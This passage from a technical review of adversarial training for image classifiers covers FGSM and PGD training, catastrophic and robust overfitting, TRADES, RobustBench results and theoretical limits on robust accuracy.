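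Theorists have not settled how much the mismatch matters. A surrogate loss is called calibrated if minimising it at each input also minimises the error there. Robey et al. report that Bao et al. (2020) and Meunier et al. (2022) claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear models under attack, although some non-convex ones can be. Awasthi et al. (2021) disputed the claim.

### What convergence proofs cover

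Convergence theory concerns whether the training loop reaches a low robust loss and how many updates that takes. The simplest results are for games that are convex in the defender's variables and concave in the attacker's. For these games, *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* cites a rate for stochastic gradient descent ascent, in which both players take gradient steps. With averaging, this method comes within a tolerance $\tau$ of a stationary point in about $1/\tau^2$ iterations, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many iterations.

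Adversarial training isn't a game of this kind, even for logistic regression. The loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot (x + \delta)})$ is convex in the weights, as required, but it is also convex in $\delta$, where it must be concave for the theory to apply. This causes no problem in practice, because a single sign step finds the exact worst perturbation. The remaining outer problem is convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex.

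*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* uses a version of Danskin's theorem for this convex case. It implies that the gradient $v$ at any one maximiser is a subgradient of $\phi$, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the graph of $\phi$ at $\theta$ and never rises above it. A step along $-v$ may raise $\phi$, as the step along $-a$ did, but a short enough step still brings the weights closer to the best weights $\hat\theta$:

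$$\|\theta - \eta v - \hat\theta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2^2 - 2\eta\,\big(\phi(\theta) - \phi(\hat\theta)\big) + \eta^2 \|v\|_2^2$$

Unless $\theta$ is already optimal, the middle term outweighs the last one when $\eta$ is small. Let $R$ be the initial distance to $\hat\theta$ and $G$ the largest gradient length. Summing the inequality over $T$ updates with $\eta = R/(G\sqrt{T})$ shows that the lowest robust loss reached is within $RG/\sqrt{T}$ of the minimum. So in the convex case, training on one maximiser at a time works even though the corollary about descent directions is false.

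The same calculation allows for an imperfect attack. If the attack always gets within $\xi$ of the highest loss, the bound becomes $\xi + RG/\sqrt{T}$. With $R = 10$, $G = 1$ and 10,000 updates, the second term is 0.1, and an attack that falls short by 0.05 raises the total to 0.15. More updates can shrink the 0.1, but reducing the 0.05 requires a stronger attack.

None of this carries over directly to deep networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights. Some proofs for neural networks cover only very wide networks with particular starting weights, and assume that the attacker always finds the best perturbation. Robey and colleagues also cite a result by Mianjy and Arora (2024) that guarantees convergence for two-class classification when the attacker maximises a "reflected" form of cross-entropy. This approach also gives the two players different losses.

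Other work studies only the weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent converges more slowly when gradients vary a lot between batches. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei and colleagues (2022) propose an optimiser called ENGM and prove that its convergence rate doesn't depend on this variance. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), ENGM improved a wide range of adversarial training methods. Changing the outer optimisation in this way also reduced robust overfitting, which is evidence that the attacker's surrogate loss isn't the only cause.

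## Experiments on training with weak and strong attacks

Since PGD can miss the highest loss in the ball, only experiments can show how strong the training attack needs to be. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture, a residual network with layers ten times the usual width, in three ways at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network classified correctly, with 20 steps of PGD in the last column:

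| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photographs | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained network resists FGSM almost perfectly but does not resist PGD at all. It did well on its own training objective, with an average loss of 0.006 on the attacked training images, compared with 0.022 for the PGD-trained network. But FGSM had stopped finding the high losses in the ball, so a low loss under FGSM was not evidence of a low worst-case loss. PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy by eight points and raised accuracy under PGD by 42 points.

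The 46-point difference between the two kinds of adversarial training is far too large to be chance, but the number of steps isn't necessarily the cause, because the two attacks also differ in starting point and step size. The result also depends on $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues note that for small balls the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD, and is then a reasonable attack to train on.

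### Networks too small for PGD training

Even when a simple boundary separates two classes of points, separating the cubes around those points can take a much more complicated one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with a series of convolutional networks, each twice the size of the last. The smallest had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. They report that small networks trained on PGD can end up giving every image the same class, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate.

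This can happen because a small network may get a lower robust loss by ignoring the image than by using it. With ten classes, a network that ignores the image and gives each class a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 under any attack. Suppose a small network instead keeps 99% on the true class for half the images, but the attack pushes the other half down to 1%. Its robust loss is $(0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31$, which is slightly higher.

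The narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks didn't collapse under PGD training. It classified 79.4% of photographs correctly without an attack and 43.7% under PGD. The wide network was 7.9 points better without an attack but only 2.1 points better under PGD, although its loss on attacked training images was fifty times lower (0.022 compared with 1.11). Most of that improvement didn't carry over to new images.

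Limited capacity may also explain why Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gained nothing from training ImageNet models on iterative attacks. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

### Label leaking

In the table above, the FGSM-trained network is more accurate on attacked photographs (95.1%) than on the originals (90.3%). Kurakin and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet, where their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of the original images correctly and 88.7% after an FGSM attack with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale.

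Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A linear model with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, shows how. FGSM adds $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is one fixed pattern for the first class and its negative for the second. A network that learns to detect the pattern can infer the label without using the object's features. They call this label leaking, and count a label as leaked if the network classifies an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it didn't.

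Some of their evidence supports this well. The effect disappeared when the attack targeted the network's least likely class, a method that doesn't require the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. In a shorter experiment, training on ordinary FGSM gave 85.3% accuracy under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8$. Training on a version that used the network's predicted label gave 40.9%, hardly better than the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training.

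But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the training attack never used the true label. It suggests instead that training on one-step attacks changes the loss surface so that the FGSM step lowers the loss. Moving the original image one to three pixel levels along the gradient did slightly reduce the loss.

One-step training doesn't make a network robust even when it avoids label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on the least-likely-class attack. It had 23.5% accuracy under the basic iterative method at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with 26.4% for the ordinary network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, attributes the apparent robustness of such networks mainly to gradient masking.

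### How the loss bends

A single pixel is enough to show how bending the loss defeats FGSM. Let $\varepsilon = 1$, and suppose a two-class network has the margin

$$m(\delta) = -1.5 + 7\delta - 7.5\delta^2$$

where a positive margin means an error. At $\delta = 0$ the slope is 7, so FGSM jumps to $\delta = 1$. The margin there is −2, so the network is more confident in the right answer than it was before the attack. Yet it errs everywhere between $\delta = 1/3$ and $\delta = 3/5$. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches that interval on its second step.

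Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the corresponding failure in training catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on one-step attacks becomes steadily more robust to PGD for a while, and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. The drop can be abrupt because the process reinforces itself:

- A weight update happens to bend the loss downwards near the points where FGSM lands.
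- The training loss on those images falls, so further updates in the same direction pay off.
- FGSM now lands where the loss is low, and the high losses elsewhere in the ball no longer appear in any batch.

The training loss improves even when accuracy under PGD collapses, so Wong and colleagues run PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stop when they see the collapse. With this check, one network ended with 38.9% accuracy under PGD instead of 0%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.1% because training had stopped so early.

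*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that when a network collapses during one-step training, a few batches of PGD training restore its robustness, and one-step training can then continue. With this repair, FGSM training from a zero start kept its robust accuracy through several collapses. Training with random starts and no repair collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

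### Random starts

Wong and colleagues found that a one-line change often prevents the collapse. They start from a uniformly random point in the ball, take one sign step and clip the result. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points:

| Training attack | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
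| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0 | 42.4 | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

These results show that training with a single-step attack can produce a network with substantial resistance to PGD, so the number of steps wasn't the only reason Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed.

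Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training with random starts is as effective as PGD training. That holds if the comparison is with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues published for a different architecture and a weaker test. In Wong and colleagues' own table, where both methods use the same speed-ups, PGD training is 4.6 points ahead. The fairer conclusion is that one-step training achieves most of PGD training's robustness in less than a fifth of the time.

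For CIFAR-10, the PGD test alone can't rule out gradient masking as the explanation for the remaining 46%. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues used Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver, which doesn't depend on gradients, to test two small networks trained at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, one with FGSM from random starts and one with PGD. Their verified accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ were 96.8% and 96.7%, so one-step training had produced real robustness at that radius. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the solver couldn't finish in a reasonable time for either network.

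Wong and colleagues suggest that random starts work because the training examples then cover the whole ball. Starting from zero moves nearly every pixel by exactly $\pm\varepsilon$, as does a step of $2\varepsilon$ from any start, and both failed. Similarly, in the one-pixel example, a step of 1 from a random start lands in the vulnerable interval about 13% of the time, while a step of 2 always lands on $-1$ or $1$, outside the interval.

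Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested and rejected this idea. They modified ten-step PGD training to see whether the variety of perturbations mattered, and the modified version reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the standard one. They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

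The shortening is easy to calculate if the signs of the gradient don't depend on the starting point. With a step of $\varepsilon$, half the pixels end at the edge of their range and the other half are spread evenly between zero and the edge, so the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{2/3}\,\varepsilon \approx 0.82\varepsilon$. A step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gives $0.89\varepsilon$, and a step of $2\varepsilon$ gives the full $\varepsilon$. So the failure at 16/255 fits both explanations, and only the modified PGD experiment distinguishes between them. With 3,072 pixel values, the total length of the perturbation also hardly varies from one random start to the next, so a random start in high dimensions acts more like a consistently shorter step than like one that is occasionally close to full length.

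If this is right, random starts should stop working once the ball is large enough, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that collapse does return at larger $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a shortened step still has a typical size of 13/255 per pixel, well above the 8/255 at which a zero start already fails. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had reported severe label leaking and gradient masking with one-step training on ImageNet at a budget of 16 levels, and similar problems on CIFAR-10. It used two steps of 8 levels instead.

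Longer training also brings back the collapse. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that random starts delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but didn't prevent it. Wong and colleagues trained for far fewer epochs.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy is to penalise the bending itself. If the loss were linear across the ball, its input gradient would point the same way everywhere. Their penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the ball:

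$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

Training minimises the loss on FGSM examples plus a multiple of the penalty $\Omega$, which is zero for a linear function. In the one-pixel example, the slope changes sign at $\delta = 0.47$, so 27% of random points have a gradient opposite to the one at zero. The cosine between the two gradients is −1 at those points, and $\Omega$ is 0.53. Lowering $\Omega$ would straighten the curve, and FGSM would again step in the correct direction.

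Gradient alignment treats the cause of the failure more directly than a random start does, but it is slow. The penalty contains input gradients, so each weight update has to differentiate through a backward pass. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports 3.0 hours for a CIFAR-10 run with gradient alignment and 2.3 hours for ten-step PGD training on the same type of graphics card. In that comparison, gradient alignment lost the speed advantage that is the reason for using one-step attacks, and the PGD-trained network was also more robust.

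### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) had found another way to save computation. Backpropagation moves from the loss towards the input, so a pass that computes the input gradient can also compute the weight gradient at little extra cost. PGD training uses only the input gradient from each attack step and discards the rest. "Free" adversarial training uses both. It keeps the same batch for $m$ passes in a row, and on each pass it

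- computes both gradients at the current weights and perturbation,
- adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the input gradient to the perturbation and clips it to the ball, and
- updates the weights with the weight gradient from the same pass.

The weights therefore change $m$ times per batch while the attack takes $m$ steps. To keep the total computation equal to that of ordinary training, the method divides the number of passes through the data by $m$. A run of 80 epochs with $m = 8$ therefore makes only ten separate passes through the photographs. Each weight update is also one step behind the attack, because it uses the perturbation from before the latest step.

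Free training doesn't reset the perturbation between batches, so the attack on each new batch starts from a perturbation made for other images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for this to be a good starting point and guessed that it helped simply because it wasn't zero, which led them to try random starts. With the same speed-ups, free training reached 46.2% accuracy under their PGD test in 21 minutes. Each epoch took half as long as an epoch of one-step training, which needs separate passes for the attack and the weights, but free training needed many more epochs. It took 17 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under PGD, while one-step training took 6.

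### One-step training under AutoAttack

Wong and colleagues' figures come from PGD alone. You and Lee later tested several kinds of training with AutoAttack as well, again at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. They kept the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD on validation images:

| Training | Attack steps | No attack (%) | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Hours |
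|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 76.0 | 44.3 | 41.4 | 0.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 84.3 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 0.9 |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 81.2 | 47.4 | 45.2 | 0.6 |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 1 | 82.9 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 3.0 |
| FGSM, prior-guided start | 1 | 81.5 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 0.9 |
| PGD | 10 | 81.5 | 51.8 | 48.3 | 2.3 |
| TRADES | 10 | 82.1 | 52.8 | 50.2 | 3.5 |

N-FGSM uses stronger random noise and doesn't clip the final perturbation to the ball. The prior-guided start, Jia and colleagues' method, stores each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch. It matches ten-step PGD training in less than half the time. Calling it a one-step attack is a little misleading, since the stored perturbation receives many steps over many epochs, though the weights change between steps. The table reports the best version of each network, so it can't show whether any of the runs collapsed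 later.

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each batch of 128 images into four groups by the network's confidence in the true class, then doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. The network did not collapse when the high-confidence images had the larger budget, but it did when the low-confidence images had it, most of which it already misclassified. When the researchers instead used 32 groups of four images, lowering the budget to 4/255 for the least confident group raised ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.5.

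Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), gives each image a budget between 4/255 and 12/255 according to its confidence. It also changes the training labels of misclassified images so that they put less weight on the leading wrong class. The table compares its best version on CIFAR-10 with three earlier methods, in percent:

| Method | Attack steps in training | PGD, 50 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack | AutoAttack |
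|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDG | 1 | 59.3 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| TDAT | 1 | 55.4 | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| FGSM-PGK | 1 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 48.9 |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 49.5 |

DDG leads by almost four points under PGD, but under AutoAttack it ties with TDAT and falls behind the other two. Zhao and colleagues describe DDG as more robust than earlier fast methods, which is true only for some attacks. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, DDG again comes first under 50-step PGD but not under AutoAttack.

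Accuracy is 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, about twice the drop for LAS-AWP, and the lower figure is the better guide to robustness. Most of the drop already appears under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimizes the margin instead of cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues explain that PGD pushes an image away from the true class in general, while the Carlini–Wagner attack pushes it toward the easiest wrong class.

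### TRADES

All the methods so far train on the loss at attacked images. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem in two. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the network misclassifies the original or because the network gets the original right but has an adversarial example in the ball. So

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

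Under PGD, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network has 54.2% error, made up of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error. Their ordinary network has 4.8% clean error and 91.7% boundary error. PGD training more than halved the boundary error but added about eight points of clean error.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

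The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's probabilities from their original values, whether or not those values were right, so the inner attack doesn't use the label. The attack starts from a small random perturbation because the divergence is at its minimum at $\delta = 0$ and its gradient there is zero.

In the TRADES loss, $\beta$ sets how much weight stability under perturbation gets relative to accuracy on the original image. Suppose two networks classify an image with two possible classes. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the second gives it 0.7, and in both cases the worst perturbation lowers it to 0.6. Adversarial training scores them equally because its loss depends only on the 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the TRADES loss is 0.33 for the first network and 0.38 for the second. With $\beta =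 6$, a common setting, the losses are 1.46 and 0.49, so the second network now has the lower loss because its prediction changes less under perturbation.

In You and Lee's comparison, TRADES scored 1.8 points higher than PGD training under AutoAttack and had slightly higher ordinary accuracy, but used about 50% more computation. The 1.8-point lead is not large, but it is probably real, since the sampling error is about half a point per figure.

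You and Lee propose a related loss of their own. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in the network's scores under attack. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores with limited curvature, the loss on the attacked image is at most

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \Delta z \cdot \nabla_z L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac14 \|\Delta z\|_2^2$$

Like TRADES, this bound combines the clean loss with a penalty for changing the output. With PGD examples, training on it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 49.9%. With random-start FGSM examples, it lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5%, which You and Lee blame on the poor quality of the one-step examples. The bound is only guaranteed for the perturbation that the attack returns, and may not hold for a worse one that the attack missed.

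### Robust overfitting

Even training on a strong attack can go on for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then declines, while the robust loss on the training images keeps falling. They observed this on several datasets and under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds steady or improves long after the network has fitted its training data.

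Mądry and colleagues' wide network was much more robust to attack on its training images than on test images. Its loss on training images under a seven-step attack was 0.022, which means it misclassified at most about 3% of them. The same attack caused errors on 50% of test images.

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting appears only on images that the network hasn't trained on. After a catastrophic collapse, PGD succeeds on the training images too, so a batch of training data is enough to detect the collapse. To stop training at the right time when robust overfitting is the problem, the developer has to set aside validation images, attack them regularly and keep the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on them.

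Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the gains that later algorithms, including TRADES, had claimed over PGD training. They also tried standard remedies such as stronger regularisation and data augmentation, but none of these used alone did significantly better than early stopping. If a new method's best version is compared with an older method's final version, an apparent improvement can therefore come from the stopping time. The comparison by You and Lee avoids this problem by stopping every method early, and TRADES keeps a small lead.

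The size of the decline varies widely. Zhao and colleagues tested MART, a ten-step method that emphasizes misclassified images. Between its best and final versions, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only half a point on CIFAR-10, but from 20.9% to 12.4% on Tiny ImageNet. They trained for 110 epochs and first lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, which left little time for the usual decline. The loss of only 0.7 points they report for DDG on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that DDG prevents robust overfitting.

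Researchers have proposed causes of overfitting other than the surrogate loss, which Robey and colleagues blame, and the weight updates, which Dabouei and colleagues changed. Li and Spratling (2023) point to the loss around each input, which becomes more curved during training and weakens the smoothing effect of adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting share a cause, which is that the network suddenly becomes very confident about particular training examples and keeps them memorised.

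Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images during training, because if a small change in the weights sharply raises the robust loss, the solution may depend on chance features of the training set. LAS-AWP, which includes this step, had a final result that matched its best on all three of Zhao and colleagues' datasets. On one of them, Tiny ImageNet, MART's final result was 8.6 points below its best. The two methods also generate their training attacks differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the weights.

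## How far adversarial training goes with more data, compute and larger models

A better training loss alone adds little robust accuracy, as TRADES's lead of about two points over PGD training suggests. Larger gains have come from training bigger networks on many more images. In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It classified 93.68% of test images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on four of the leaderboard's tracks with ordinary models, and found that none of the robust models was newer than 2024.

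The leaderboard's maintainers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, also publish tables of the models that anyone can download. In May 2026, these were the leaders, with accuracy in percent:

| Data | Norm and ε | Network | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
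| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The ImageNet perturbation budget is half the usual CIFAR-10 one, so the two scores aren't comparable. The ImageNet leader is only 0.12 points ahead of the next model, a difference of six images if the test used the leaderboard's usual 5,000.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a much higher ImageNet result that isn't in that table. Its network is a very large vision transformer trained on a dataset of more than a billion captioned web images. It beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. If the previous record was the earlier leaderboard leader's 59.56%, the new one is about 71%.

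MeanSparse takes Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and reduces small variations in its internal features around their means. It appeared to beat the CIFAR-10 record, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. But APGD combined with BPDA, the method for masked gradients, lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. Bunzel still lists the model as the most robust, at 75.28%. Bunzel also lists its ImageNet counterpart at 62.12%, but Croce and colleagues now list that model at 58.92%.

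### Data, network size and training time

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 percentage points in about six years. The table shows some of the steps, using RobustBench's lowest known accuracy for each model at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width as a multiple of the standard width.

| Network | Extra training images | No attack (%) | Attacked (%) |
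|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WideResNet-70-16 | real photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021), WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
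| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two networks from 2020 are the closest to a controlled comparison. They have the same architecture, but one was also trained on about 500,000 photographs from another collection, which raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and ordinary accuracy by 5.8. The extra photographs had no human labels, so an ordinary classifier labeled them.

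Developers can also add synthetic images, which require no outside photographs. They train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and then generate as many new ones as they want. During adversarial training, they mix generated and original images in every batch. This helps because a robust network has to classify correctly throughout a ball around each training point, and with the generated images those points cover more of the region that real photographs occupy, even though the images add no new information about the world.

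The quality of the images seems to matter as much as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% robust accuracy with 100 million images from an older generator and 67.3% with 20 million from a newer one. The training settings also changed between those papers, so the newer generator may not account for all of the improvement.

Larger networks make better use of the extra data. With 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 58.5% for an 18-layer network, 63.4% for the WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for the WideResNet-70-16. More data also makes longer training worthwhile. With only 50,000 images, robust overfitting sets in and the developer has to stop training early. Wang and colleagues found in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that with enough generated images, the overfitting faded and further training kept helping.

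### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy that the same architecture reaches with ordinary training. Bunzel collected the missing figures. Robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm and 3.5 under ℓ2, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet. The robust model beat its matched baseline in only two cases, both times by less than half a point.

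These averages are a rough guide to how much clean accuracy models lose today in exchange for robustness. They include every leaderboard entry since 2018, and four of the 98 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models have less than 2% robust accuracy, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a result for ordinary training on the exact one. On CIFAR-100, keeping only exact matches reduces the gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

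The newest CIFAR-10 models lose much less ordinary accuracy. The ten most robust average 93.65%, about two points below the 96.00% of a typical matched ordinary network. However, many of the ten were trained on tens of millions of synthetic images, while the ordinary networks had none. The best ordinary classifier of any kind reaches 99.50%, almost six points above the average of the ten.

Robust networks also have lower confidence in their correct predictions. Salvatore and colleagues put a robust network's typical confidence at 60 to 70% on the CIFAR-10 images it classifies correctly, while ordinary networks are often above 95%.

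### Why robustness can take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a classification problem can be easy to learn from one example but hard to learn robustly. Each class has an average image, $\theta$ for the label $y = 1$ and $-\theta$ for $y = -1$, and every example is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise:

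$$x = y\theta + \sigma z, \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

A natural classifier uses the average of the training examples as its weights $w$, after reversing the sign of those with $y = -1$. Suppose there are $d = 3072$ pixels, every $\theta_i$ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4$. With a single training example, each weight is $w_i = \theta_i \pm 4$ or so, which is mostly noise. But the noise has random signs, so it nearly cancels in the sum $w \cdot x$, and the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time.

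An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can reduce the correct class's score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The noise no longer cancels because the sum uses absolute values. Here the average $|w_i|$ is 3.3, while the signal contributes 1 per pixel. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attack removes about 1.65 per pixel, and accuracy falls to about 2%.

More examples fix this by reducing the noise in the weights. With 25 examples, the standard deviation of the noise drops from 4 to 0.8, and the average of $|w_i|$ drops to 1.08. The attack then removes only 0.54 per pixel, and the classifier is almost always right under attack.

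By the same calculation, the noise in each weight after $n$ examples is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the attack stays weaker than the signal only if $n$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2 \sigma^2$. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. At that upper limit, robust learning takes of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor, so the need for extra data isn't specific to averaging.

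They also gave a case where the right architecture removes the need for extra examples. If every pixel is either −1 or 1 before the attack, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. A linear classifier needs many more examples to be robust unless it rounds the pixels first. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robust accuracy has been much easier to reach on them than on CIFAR-10.

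Extra images raised robust accuracy a lot on CIFAR-10, which fits this theory. The results don't confirm the $\sqrt{d}$ rate, because that rate assumes data drawn from two Gaussians, and photographs aren't distributed that way.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy however much data there is

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a different obstacle, which remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature usually agrees with it, and many weak features each carry a little information:

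$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a single weak feature is nearly useless because its mean is a tenth of its standard deviation. The average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

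An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.2$ can subtract $0.2y$ from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, so it has the same distribution as in the other class. The accuracy of the classifier that averages the weak features falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is at 1 or −1, too far from zero for the attacker to flip, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy. In this example, the robust classifier is about five points less accurate than the averaging classifier when there is no attack.

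No cleverer classifier avoids this. Consider inputs where the strong feature points to one class and the weak features have the other class's mean. Without an attack, 5% of inputs are like this, and the weak features are right. Under the attack, 95% are like this, and the strong feature is right. The two kinds of input have identical distributions, so whatever answer the classifier gives is correct for one and wrong for the other. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can side with the strong feature on at most a fifth of these inputs, because $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. Its accuracy under attack is then at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. In general, a classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

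$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The argument assumes that some features are useful on average but can be reversed by the attacker within the budget. It shows that such a conflict is possible, but whether it occurs in photographs has to be tested empirically.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

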